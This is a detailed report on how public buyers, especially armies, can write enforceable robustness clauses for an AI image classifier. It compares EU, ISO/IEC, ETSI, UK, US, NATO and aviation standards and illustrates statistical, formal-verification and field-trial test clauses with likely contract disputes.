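| Domain and perturbations | The intended purpose, which the provider defines; no limits on faults or attacks | Operating circumstances and the attacker's knowledge, for the provider to determine; "small" has no figure |
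| Measure and threshold | The provider chooses both and declares the level | A short subclause on acceptance criteria |
| Test procedure | Testing against thresholds set beforehand | Headings for attack selection, test design and red-team testing |
| Consequence | Action by public authorities | No clause on remedies |

An authority can fine the provider or order a product off the market, but neither gets the buyer a repaired classifier or a refund. The buyer can still use the supplier's legal duties as evidence. If the supplier declares 90 per cent accuracy in fog and the buyer's own test finds 84, the supplier has to explain why its published figure is higher.

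### Standards that cost money to read

Both sides of a contract need to read the standards it cites, and most of these must be bought. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 costs at least €76.70 in Germany. BSI's *PD CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2024), the British edition of the technical report, costs €292.94 before tax. An online shop offered the same text, as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), for €55.53 in late 2024. The free preview of prEN 18282 ends in the definitions, before the acceptance criteria. ETSI's standards are free to download, which is a practical reason to cite EN 304 223 where it covers what the contract needs.

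A defence ministry can easily afford these sums, but they add up for a small bidder that must buy every document in a chain of references before it can price the job. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness because copyright restricts access to the official one. A supplier's engineers might do the same and build to a definition that the contract does not use.

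In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. In its 2025 decision, the Commission therefore acknowledged that people may request access to the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The ruling doesn't cover ISO/IEC 24029, because none of its parts is a harmonised standard. In April 2026, during an inquiry into access to the committee's agendas, minutes and list of participants, the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided about documents from the drafting process. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record, which includes a reply from the European Commission (2026).

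A buyer can avoid most of the problem by writing the definitions, limits and test steps into the contract in its own words, because copyright generally protects a standard's text and not the method it describes. If the exact wording matters, the buyer can buy all bidders licensed copies.

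## What military acquisition rules ask for

The AI Act exempts exclusively military systems, so an army that buys the truck classifier has to rely on its contract and its own government's acquisition rules. Britain and the United States have detailed rules on testing military AI, which require officials to have robustness tested but let each programme set its own pass mark. NATO began work on a certification standard in 2023.

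### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the policy that British defence staff must apply when they develop, buy or use AI. Version 1.1 of its first part dates from November 2024 and still appears to be the latest public version, although the ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years. The policy covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, such as the truck classifier.

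JSP 936 requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", but it uses "robust" in an unusual sense. A reliable system performs acceptably in its intended use, while a robust one responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. For example, the truck classifier might be designed for daylight with visibility of at least two kilometres. Finding trucks in fog with three kilometres' visibility would then require what ISO/IEC calls robustness and the ministry calls reliability. A photograph taken at one kilometre's visibility would be outside the intended design, and a classifier that refuses to label it may count as robust in the ministry's sense. If a contract uses "robust" without defining it, the supplier could build a good refusal mechanism when the buyer wanted better detection.

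In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" a recommended one. These compulsory duties matter most for robustness:

- Define performance targets for the operating context, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.
- Test across the whole operational design domain (the ministry's term for the domain), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases.
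- Define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs that can reasonably be expected from outside the design.
- Analyse how an adversary could cause a wrong output with a misleading input or by poisoning the data.
- After an update, test both the old behaviour and the new.

The project chooses the targets, and the official responsible for the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate. The phrase "a level of confidence that matches the risk" allows very different amounts of testing. If the classifier may miss at most 5 per cent of trucks, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes a test of 59 trucks with no misses, but 80 per cent confidence takes only 32, and an official could defend either.

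Where AI replaces an existing method, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests a target called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a project use what people already achieve as its baseline. Suppose analysts find 90 per cent of trucks in clear air and 80 per cent in fog, while a classifier finds 97 per cent in clear air and 75 per cent in fog. If half the photographs are foggy, the analysts average 85 per cent and the classifier 86. On a natural reading, the classifier meets the target even though it is five percentage points worse than the analysts in fog.

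JSP 936 requires a separate team to verify the system, using data kept apart from the training data. It does not specify whether this team works for the ministry, the supplier or a laboratory. The ministry has a platform that could produce comparable results. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot in which suppliers test their models against defence use cases, to help the ministry identify the best ones.

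JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, and it binds suppliers only through their contracts. Teams that buy AI "must require" suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product that deserves the necessary confidence. In UK Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a member asked about putting testing requirements into private defence contracts, and the minister Luke Pollard replied that under JSP 936 bought-in AI must meet the same standards as the ministry's own. Officials still have to write that requirement into the supplier's contract.

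The duties on officials are also flexible. A cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and a project that cannot comply may tailor the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, may contain more detail, but the public cannot currently see it, according to *Supporting Resources* from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Suppliers can read the newer AI Practitioner's Handbook. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* explains that the handbook provides templates for model cards and system cards, which record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A buyer could make a completed card a deliverable, but a card that accurately records poor performance would still meet that requirement.

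### The American test manual

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines whether it can survive attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the truck classifier does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning for now.

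The manual does not define robustness, but it requires a dataset for testing it. This "independent test dataset" shares no items with the training data, and the testers do not show it to the developer. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, to demonstrate robustness to changing conditions. The manual also describes an ordinary "test dataset", which developers and testers share. A contract should specify an "independent test dataset", so that the supplier cannot see the test photographs in advance.

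The manual goes further on attacks than the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods. Live-fire tests "must" include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, without limiting the size of the change, so it covers paint and camouflage nets. But it defines extraction as the ordinary use of AI to retrieve information from data. The word presumably means stealing a model or its training data when it appears in the list of attacks, and a contract should specify this. The manual leaves testers to decide which attacks to run, how strong they should be and how many can succeed before the result is unacceptable.

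The programme sets the pass mark through its own requirements process. An integrated test team, which must include AI experts, helps choose the metrics and informs the requirements and contracts. An operational test agency runs the operational tests and withholds the independent data with the help of a "trusted agent" appointed for the programme. This is a stronger guarantee of independence than EN 304 223 offers, since ETSI only recommends independent testers.

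These duties bind the department's own organisations. The Department of Defense tells its testers to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the supplier's models, training data and training methods. Without that access, the testers could not run attacks that need a copy of the network. Many suppliers regard trained weights as their most valuable secret, so the buyer should negotiate access before signing.

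Under American law, a major weapons programme must complete initial operational testing before full-rate production. By then the government may already have accepted early units. If the classifier does badly in that testing, the department can stop buying it, but the supplier has to repair the delivered units or refund their price only if the contract requires it.

The department may also lack the staff to set sensible thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists 378 AI use cases across the department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts for that work by February 2026, and that the council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

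### Frameworks that Congress and the White House have ordered

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 could lead to requirements that bind suppliers directly. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow the framework. The framework has to cover data poisoning and "adversarial tampering". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) connects it to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the scheme under which defence contractors already demonstrate their cybersecurity. Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report after 180 days, and there is no public sign that the department has issued the framework.

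A neighbouring provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy on AI security by mid-June 2026, with standards for testing systems against corruption and manipulation. It lists seven threats, including tampering with a model, stealing it and inserting malicious instructions into a prompt. The list omits changes to the objects a classifier sees, such as an enemy painting a truck so that the classifier misidentifies it. The list is illustrative, so the department could add that threat, but a policy that follows the list closely could protect the model from tampering and theft while leaving the classifier easy to fool.

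WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a third provision, Section 1533, requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027. A buyer who signs a contract before then has to supply its own standards and procedures.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises it for not defining the "substantial" model update that requires revalidation, or specifying how often to re-evaluate a retrained model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears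 to be public. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* notes that the memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and predicts that contract requirements will follow.

The department can write enforceable AI clauses. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance from October 2026 on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. The guidance includes ready-made contract wording, gives a supplier 15 business days to answer a notice of a suspected breach, and treats compliance as a material term. An official buying an image classifier could use the same structure for robustness, because a measured miss rate would be easier to prove than ideological bias.

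### NATO's certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI (NATO, 2023). The standard was meant to include quality controls and to help companies and institutions check that new projects comply with international law and with NATO's norms and values. NATO expected to finish it by the end of 2023, but the UK Ministry of Defence still described it as under development in November 2024. No public version appears to exist, so people outside the process cannot tell who would set the pass mark or run the tests.

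The standard builds on NATO's six principles for the use of AI, which include reliability, governability and bias mitigation. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO listed robustness under reliability and promised to test it within well-defined use cases. A certificate based on those principles might confirm that a supplier had defined its use case and tested the product. A buyer could not learn from it how many trucks the classifier finds in fog unless the standard requires the certificate to report results. Even when finished, the standard would probably bind a supplier only through a national rule or a contract.

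### Which standards the military texts cite

None of the binding British and American texts below cites ISO/IEC 24029 or an ETSI document:

| Text | Outside standards and frameworks that it names |
|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | British defence standards on safety, human factors and the environment; one ISO standard, on human-centred design |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | None from outside the US government |
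| Section 1512 | None by name; it calls for "industry-recognized frameworks" |
| Section 1513 | The 800 series of NIST, the US standards agency |

The first two documents do not mention ETSI's EN 304 223 because they appeared in late 2024, before its first version was published in April 2025. Timing does not explain why they also omit ISO/IEC 24029, whose first two parts were already available.

Supporting guidance could still cite these standards. The documents to check are the unpublished second part of JSP 936 and two US Department of Defense guidebooks on testing during development: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion on autonomous systems, dated September 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). Guidance would not make a standard binding on a supplier, but it could help an official justify citing one.

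The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* follows the ISO/IEC texts more closely. It warns that adversarial attacks could be especially dangerous in military applications. An annex on the properties of trustworthy AI takes its definition of robustness from EN ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology. The definition keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" and adds that the level of performance is the one "intended by their developers", so the supplier chooses it. For metrics, the annex suggests measuring errors and delays, introducing faults and simulating attacks. A buyer could use these as headings for a test plan.

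British policy allows a project to fill the gap itself. Under JSP 936, organisations that develop AI capabilities must review the latest government and commercial standards, and programmes should adopt civil standards where possible. EN 304 223 began as British government guidance, so a British team starting work now would find it hard to justify not considering it.

### The American preference for consensus standards

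American law also favours civil standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be inconsistent with the law or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a consensus body has to be open and balanced, follow due process and offer a way to appeal. The circular also allows a standard to be considered "impractical" if it is inadequate for an agency's mission or less useful than another.

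The rule also applies to the Department of Defense. In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry had already told the armed services to prefer performance and commercial specifications and to use military ones only with a waiver.

The rule gives a supplier little leverage over robustness, because it governs which standard an agency uses when it needs one and does not oblige the agency to set a robustness standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods, is the best candidate for such a standard because it is the only finished standard in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. If the department wrote its own rules on how to state a stability property, it would have to consider using ISO/IEC 24029-2 or explain why that was impractical. It could fairly answer that the standard sets no level of robustness and does not describe camouflage.

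In Section 1513, Congress also directs the department to draw on the 800 series. NIST, rather than a consensus body, writes this series after public comment. The "industry-recognized frameworks" in Section 1512 could more easily include ISO/IEC or ETSI texts.

### Civil aviation writes its own standard

SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, are preparing a joint document on machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before citing it. The first edition focuses on models whose training ends before they enter service.

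The draft asks for evidence that a system works within a described operating domain. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the developer lists the conditions that affect it, such as distance, approach angle, daylight and rain, and gives a range for each. These ranges determine what data the developer has to collect. The developer then has to show that the data cover the ranges and that the trained model performs across them, including at the edges and with degraded images. Good results in dry weather don't count as evidence for rain. The rest of the aircraft has to cope safely with conditions outside the domain. JSP 936 uses the same idea and the same term, "operational design domain".

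The main difference between military acquisition and civil aviation is how the acceptable failure rate is set. In civil aviation, a safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how often each function may fail, and the certification authority has to accept the result. An army has no comparable limit on how often a network may miss a truck. In aviation, a "major" failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 flight hours without a failure. Designers therefore add monitors and backups so that the network does not have to meet the figure by itself.

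The aviation standard is meant for safety-related functions. If the truck classifier only labels photographs for an analyst on the ground, it will probably fall outside the scope, even though it is carried on the aircraft, but a network that helps the same aircraft land would be covered. Military airworthiness authorities commonly accept DO-178C, the civil standard for ordinary aircraft software, so they may well accept its machine-learning counterpart.

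### A common vocabulary and a capable enemy

Supporters of civil standards can cite *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence programmes, which attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to uncertainty about requirements and testing and expects clear, consistent requirements to speed it up. A company that sells to both a road operator and an army would prefer to describe its domain and count its failures once for both buyers. Common standards would also help allies. At present a British official and a European Defence Agency expert can both call the truck classifier "robust" and mean different things, so neither can rely on the other's test report without reading the definitions.

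The first argument against civil standards is that an enemy, unlike fog, adapts to the classifier. An opponent who learns that it relies on the shape of a truck's cab will cover the cab. The attack measures from ISO/IEC and ETSI mostly concern changes to an image's pixel values, not nets, decoys or mud, and a public committee is unlikely to learn which of these an enemy will use.

Secrecy causes practical difficulties too. A buyer may need the contract to state, for example, that the classifier fails when visibility is below two kilometres, but an enemy could use that information to decide when to move. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification as the data, so a civil laboratory without clearance could not test it. However, secrecy is a weaker reason to reject the standards themselves. The ISO/IEC documents require the supplier to document the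 domain, but the parties can keep that description in a classified annex.

The UK Ministry of Defence has a workable way to combine the two, called the "military delta". A project that buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system for military use must identify how the military domain differs from the original one and test for any drop in performance. Suppose an army buys a civilian drone that carries the road operator's lorry classifier. The army can use the supplier's existing results for lorries on open roads in daylight, but it has to test the nets, the forest edges and the deliberate attacks, and set its own threshold for each. These tests may outnumber those in the civil programme, and the army will have to pay for them.

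## Three robustness clauses for one aerial image classifier

An army that tests a civilian product under its own conditions needs contract wording for those tests. Published templates provide some of that wording but leave the buyer to fill in the numbers.

### What European and American templates provide

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that a public body attaches to its main contract. They are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. An army could borrow the wording even though the AI Act does not cover its weapons and sensors.

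Article 8 of the template repeats the Act's phrase "appropriate level" and refers to two annexes. Annex G contains only an instruction for the buyer to describe the required levels of accuracy. Annex H is for the measures that the supplier must take to ensure robustness, safety and cybersecurity. Neither has a space for a robustness score. If a buyer writes "train the network on foggy photographs" in Annex H, the supplier has to do that training but doesn't have to deliver a network that works in fog. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls Article 8 an empty shell and says the 2025 revision barely changed it.

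That is fair about the score, but other articles of the template are useful. The supplier must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and hand over signed and dated test reports. Its duty to comply lasts until the contract ends and covers new versions of the system. The buyer can order an audit once a year and after any "substantial modification". The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for taking part unless the audit finds a breach.

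Two provisions need rewriting. The European Commission defines "delivery" as the moment when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions, so the supplier's statement replaces an acceptance test. Under the article on audits, the supplier has a reasonable time to remedy defects and is then in default, but only for breaches of obligations "under this article". A supplier whose network misses its accuracy level could argue that the default rule covers only its duty to cooperate with auditors.

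*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the main American text, is a memorandum to federal agencies from the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It requires contracts to let the agency evaluate an AI system regularly. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not have access to. The vendor must provide the access and time the evaluation needs. The memorandum doesn't mention a robustness score, so each agency has to supply the metric, the threshold and the photographs. It also excludes AI bought for national security systems, which would probably include an army's reconnaissance drone.

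The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has a ready-made clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies only where a large language model is a "material feature" of the purchase, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains, so it does not cover an image classifier. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause lets the government run its own automated assessments and suspend use at any time. The clause doesn't set a pass mark for performance.

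An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI, and some of its wording suits an image classifier better. It required the contractor to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks on the deployed system. The government could keep its test data private, and it could suspend use until the contractor had dealt with any performance problems. But suspension alone does not return any money, and the draft made the contractor pay decommissioning costs only for breaching the rules on ideological bias.

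### An invented system and a clause that fails

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An army is paying €2 million for the truck classifier from the earlier examples, installed on a reconnaissance drone. Onboard software finds vehicles in the camera's picture and crops each one to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network labels the crop "truck", "bus" or "car". Annex A of the contract limits the domain to daylight, camera heights of 200 to 800 metres and visibility of at least two kilometres.

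The contract wording below is an illustration, not legal advice. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law and the rest of the contract.

Suppose the contract has only one sentence on the subject: "The classifier shall be robust in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029." The army then finds that the network misses 16 per cent of trucks in fog, and it wants to reject the delivery. The sentence fails on all five parts of an enforceable clause:

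| Part | The supplier's likely defence |
|---|---|
| Property | It measured accuracy over all vehicles, which the series allows |
| Domain and perturbations | It chose light haze, because the sentence names no weather |
| Measure and threshold | It set a limit of 20 per cent and documented its reasons |
| Test procedure | It ran the test itself, on its own photographs |
| Consequence | The sentence does not provide for rejection |

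The reference is also defective because it has no part number or date. It could refer to any of the three parts, which are a technical report, a standard on proofs and an unfinished draft. The supplier could defend a network that answers "unsure" for every foggy photograph, because the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods accepts handing control to an operator as a way to achieve robustness.

### The three clauses

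The first clause is statistical and tests the network on stored photographs.

> Clause 1 (illustration). The Buyer holds one photograph of each of 1,000 trucks and 1,000 other vehicles, taken within the domain in Annex A in fog with visibility between two and five kilometres. The Independent Tester shall run the Delivered Version on each photograph as taken and again with the motion blur specified in Annex B. A truck counts as missed if either run gives any output other than "truck". Another vehicle counts as a false alarm if either run gives "truck". The Delivered Version passes if the results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of trucks and raises false alarms on fewer than 10 per cent of other vehicles.

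The words "any output other than 'truck'" cover the case where the network outputs "unsure". The limit on false alarms rules out a network that labels everything "truck".

The formal clause uses haze because a single number can describe its strength.

> Clause 2 (illustration). The Buyer holds 200 photographs of trucks, taken in clear air within the domain in Annex A. For each photograph, the Independent Tester shall try to prove that the Delivered Version gives "truck" the highest score at every haze strength t from 0 to 0.15. Haze of strength t changes each brightness value v to (1 − t) × v + 200 × t. The Independent Tester shall run the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 20 minutes per photograph, using the version, settings and computer listed in Annex C. The Delivered Version passes if the verifier proves this property for at least 170 photographs.

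At the full strength of 0.15, a black pixel rises from 0 to 30 and a white one falls from 255 to about 247, so the picture loses contrast. The range of strengths starts at 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, so a network that mislabels the original photograph also fails the test on it. The whole test takes at most 67 hours on one machine.

The empirical clause covers the whole system, including the software that crops the pictures. A badly placed crop can cut off a truck's cab, and a test on crops the buyer prepared would never reveal this error.

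> Clause 3 (illustration). The Independent Assessor shall conduct twelve flights over the training area in Annex D, six in clear air and six in fog with visibility between two and five kilometres. On each flight the drone shall pass 20 trucks and ten other vehicles, all carrying position trackers. Ten of the trucks shall be under the Buyer's standard camouflage net. A truck counts as found if the system labels it "truck" at least once during the pass. The system passes if, in clear air and in fog separately, it finds at least 102 of 120 trucks and labels no more than nine of 60 other vehicles "truck".

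The threshold of 102 trucks out of 120 is 85 per cent, but it counts trucks with and without nets together. A system that finds all 60 uncovered trucks can pass by finding only 42 of the 60 under nets, or 70 per cent. An army that cares mainly about trucks under nets should set a separate threshold for them.

Five disputes are likely with a product like this. Under the words as drafted, the probable winners are:

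| Dispute | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw rate passes but the confidence bound does not | Buyer | Supplier, because the count decides | Supplier, because the count decides |
| The verifier runs out of time | Not affected | Buyer | Not affected |
| The supplier says the test lies outside the domain | Supplier, for photographs that break a stated limit | Supplier, for photographs that break a stated limit | Buyer, because the contract names the site and the conditions |
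| The supplier retrains or compresses the network after acceptance | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| The weather changes during the trial | Not affected | Not affected | Supplier, for the flights concerned |

### A passing score with a failing confidence bound

Suppose the network misses 44 of the 1,000 trucks. The measured rate of 4.4 per cent is below the limit, but the 95 per cent upper bound, about 5.6 per cent, is above it. The buyer wins under Clause 1, which requires the results to show compliance with 95 per cent confidence.

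The result is less certain close to the line, because "95 per cent confidence" has several meanings. An exact one-sided calculation allows 38 misses. A common textbook approximation allows 39, and an exact two-sided interval allows only 36. A supplier with 39 misses and a buyer with a different formula could each produce an honest statistician. The contract can avoid this by stating the counts, and it can also provide for a second sample when the first is close:

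> The Delivered Version passes if it misses at most 35 trucks and fails if it misses 63 or more. If it misses 36 to 62, the Tester shall run it on photographs of a further 1,000 trucks, and it passes if it misses at most 82 of the 2,000. In either case it shall raise at most 84 false alarms on the 1,000 other vehicles.

A network that really misses 5 per cent of trucks still has less than a one in 20 chance of passing. One that really misses 4 per cent passes about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent under a single test of 1,000. The supplier therefore also benefits from the second sample, but the buyer has to collect the extra photographs in advance.

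Clauses 2 and 3 don't specify a confidence level, so the supplier passes with exactly 170 proofs or 102 trucks found. Even if every trial were independent, those counts would show only that the true rates are above about 80 and 79 per cent. A buyer who wants to be confident that the true rates are at least 85 per cent has to raise the pass mark or enlarge the test.

### A verifier that runs out of time

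In the second dispute, the verifier proves the property for 165 photographs, finds counterexamples for seven and runs out of time on 28. Clause 2 requires a proof for at least 170 photographs, so the supplier is five short and the buyer wins.

The supplier will answer that its network may be stable on all 28 undecided photographs, which would make 193 out of 200. The supplier may propose leaving these photographs out of the count, so that the result becomes 165 out of 172, or 96 per cent. The buyer should refuse, because a supplier would then benefit from a network that is hard to analyse. A network with 20 proofs and 180 time-outs would score 100 per cent.

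But the buyer gains nothing from rejecting a sound product because a computer was too slow to finish a proof. For haze, the tester can try to avoid this with little extra work by splitting the range from 0 to 0.15 into 15 narrower ones and trying to prove each separately.

> An undecided photograph counts as not proved. Within 14 days of the result, the Supplier may ask the Tester to divide that photograph's haze range into 15 equal parts and run the verifier for up to 20 minutes on each, at the Supplier's cost. The photograph counts as proved if the verifier proves every part. A counterexample that the Tester reproduces on the Delivered Version overrides any proof. The Delivered Version fails if there are more than ten counterexamples.

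The extra work for 28 photographs takes at most six days on one machine. The sentence on overriding protects the buyer if the verifier is faulty. The limit of ten counterexamples makes the clause stricter on known failures than on cases the verifier did not decide in time. Without it, a network with 170 proofs and 30 counterexamples would pass on the same terms as one with 170 proofs and 30 time-outs.

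### A test set that the supplier calls unfair

Suppose the network misses 47 trucks, and the supplier shows from weather records that visibility was only 1.8 kilometres when the army took 40 of the photographs. Twelve of the misses are among those 40. Without those photographs, the result is 35 misses out of 960, which would pass.

The supplier is right about the 40 photographs, because Clause 1 requires visibility between two and five kilometres. But the clause does not specify what to do about them. The supplier will want to drop the photographs, while the buyer will want to replace them and count again.

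If the supplier instead complains that the trucks were an unfamiliar Polish model, or that snow lay on the ground, the buyer wins, because Annex A limits the light, height and visibility but not the truck model or snow. A supplier that needs such limits has to ask for them before it signs.

The difficulty is timing. The supplier should raise its objections before anyone knows the score, but it can't inspect photographs that the buyer is keeping secret from it. The buyer can disclose the facts about each photograph without the picture:

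> At least 30 days before the test, the Buyer shall give the Supplier the time, camera height and measured visibility for every photograph in the test set, and 100 other photographs from the same collection. The Supplier may object within 14 days. The Tester shall decide each objection using only Annex A and replace any excluded photograph with one from a sealed reserve before running the network. Neither party may object later, unless it shows that the disclosed data were false.

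A clause that compared performance in fog and clear air would also be open to dispute. When a test uses two separate datasets, the ISO/IEC draft requires the tested condition to be the main difference between them. If the army took its clear photographs on a motorway and its foggy ones at the edge of a forest, the supplier could blame the trees for a drop in performance. Clause 1 avoids this problem because it sets a limit in fog instead of measuring a drop.

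### A network that changes after acceptance

Six months after acceptance, the supplier installs a compressed network that uses less of the drone's battery. The army tests it on a new set of 1,000 trucks, and it misses 71, while the accepted version missed 33. The supplier has still met all three clauses, because they apply to the Delivered Version, which passed.

The EU template protects the buyer better here, since the supplier's duty to comply covers new versions. If the buyer has put the 5 per cent limit in Annex G, the compressed network is probably in breach. The template is less helpful for finding the breach, because it requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". The European Commission defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A supplier that listed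 compression in its original plans can argue that no new assessment is due. If the purpose stays the same, the parties also can't tell whether an assessment is required until they know whether the change affects compliance, which is what the assessment would check.

A better trigger is any change that the parties can observe:

> The Supplier shall not change the weights, their numerical precision, the software that runs them or the processor without the Buyer's written consent. Before a changed version enters service, it shall pass Clauses 1 and 2 on photographs that the Supplier has not seen. If it fails, the Supplier shall keep or restore the last accepted version at its own cost.

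American guidance supports this approach. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor roll back to the old version if it does not. GSA's March draft asked the contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer a major successor model alongside the current one for at least 30 days, which would give a buyer time to test the new model.

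The wording leaves out Clause 3 because twelve flights for every software update would be excessive. The parties could repeat the flights after any retraining, but after compression only if the Clause 1 results worsen by an agreed amount. The contract should state that the supplier is not responsible for the result if the army retrains the network itself.

### Unplanned weather in a field trial

On the ninth flight, planned as a fog flight, wet snow begins to fall. Visibility stays above two kilometres, but the system finds only nine of the 20 trucks. On the other five fog flights it found 88 out of 100. With the snow flight included, its total is 97 out of 120, and it fails. If a replacement flight goes about as well as the other five, the system will pass.

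The supplier probably wins, because Clause 3 covers only fog. The buyer can correctly reply that snow with three kilometres' visibility is within the domain in Annex A, but no clause sets a limit for snow. The army has learned that its new system may perform poorly in winter, and it has no remedy.

Clause 3 also doesn't say who pays for a replacement flight, or what happens if the fog doesn't return before the end of the season. And the assessor could be under pressure to classify the weather after seeing the score. More wording can deal with all of this:

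> The Assessor shall measure visibility and record any rain or snow every ten minutes, and shall decide whether a flight counts before seeing its results. The Buyer shall pay for replacement flights. If suitable weather does not occur within 90 days, the Buyer may accept the system conditionally and hold back 15 per cent of the price until the flights are complete. If the system finds fewer than 70 per cent of trucks on a flight that is within Annex A but does not count, the Supplier shall investigate and report within 30 days.

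Under this wording, the snow flight doesn't count, but the supplier has to explain the 45 per cent figure. An army that operates in snow should add six snow flights with a pass mark, which would raise flying costs by roughly half.

### Custody, access and the independent tester

The clauses depend on the buyer, or the independent tester on its behalf, holding the test photographs and never giving them to the supplier. Each retest also needs new photographs. With two retests and a possible second sample each time, the army could need up to 6,000 photographs of different trucks in fog. A buyer who can't collect that many has to allow fewer retests or reuse photographs that the supplier has not seen.

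The contract also has to freeze the version under test. The supplier deposits the network file, the cropping software and the program that runs the network, and the tester compares their digital fingerprints with those of the files on the delivered drones. The tester should keep an unused copy, because a right to restore the last accepted version can be exercised only if someone has kept that version.

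Clauses 1 and 3 need only a working system, but the verifier in Clause 2 needs the model's weights, and a contract template may not give the buyer access to them. An optional article in the EU template covers source code and data sets, but its purpose is to help explain individual decisions to the people they affect, and it doesn't expressly mention weights. GSA's March draft gave the government tools for running benchmarks, which would be enough for Clause 1 but not for the proof in Clause 2.

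The tester should have no stake in the result. The parties can name two or three acceptable laboratories in the contract, exclude any that helped build the network, and fix a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. Accreditation is useful, but it covers only the methods listed in the laboratory's scope. A laboratory accredited to test cameras may never have run a verifier, so the buyer should check the scope and ask for a trial run on a practice network.

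### From correction to rejection

The template's definition of delivery has to go, because acceptance should depend on the tester's signed report and not on the supplier's announcement. After a failure, the contract can move through a series of remedies:

1. The supplier has 60 days to correct the network and pays for a complete retest under Clauses 1 and 2. If the field trial was the test that failed, the supplier pays to repeat that as well.
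2. If the network fails again, the supplier has a further 30 days and one last retest.
3. If it fails the last retest, the buyer may reject the system and recover what it has paid, or keep it at a lower price.

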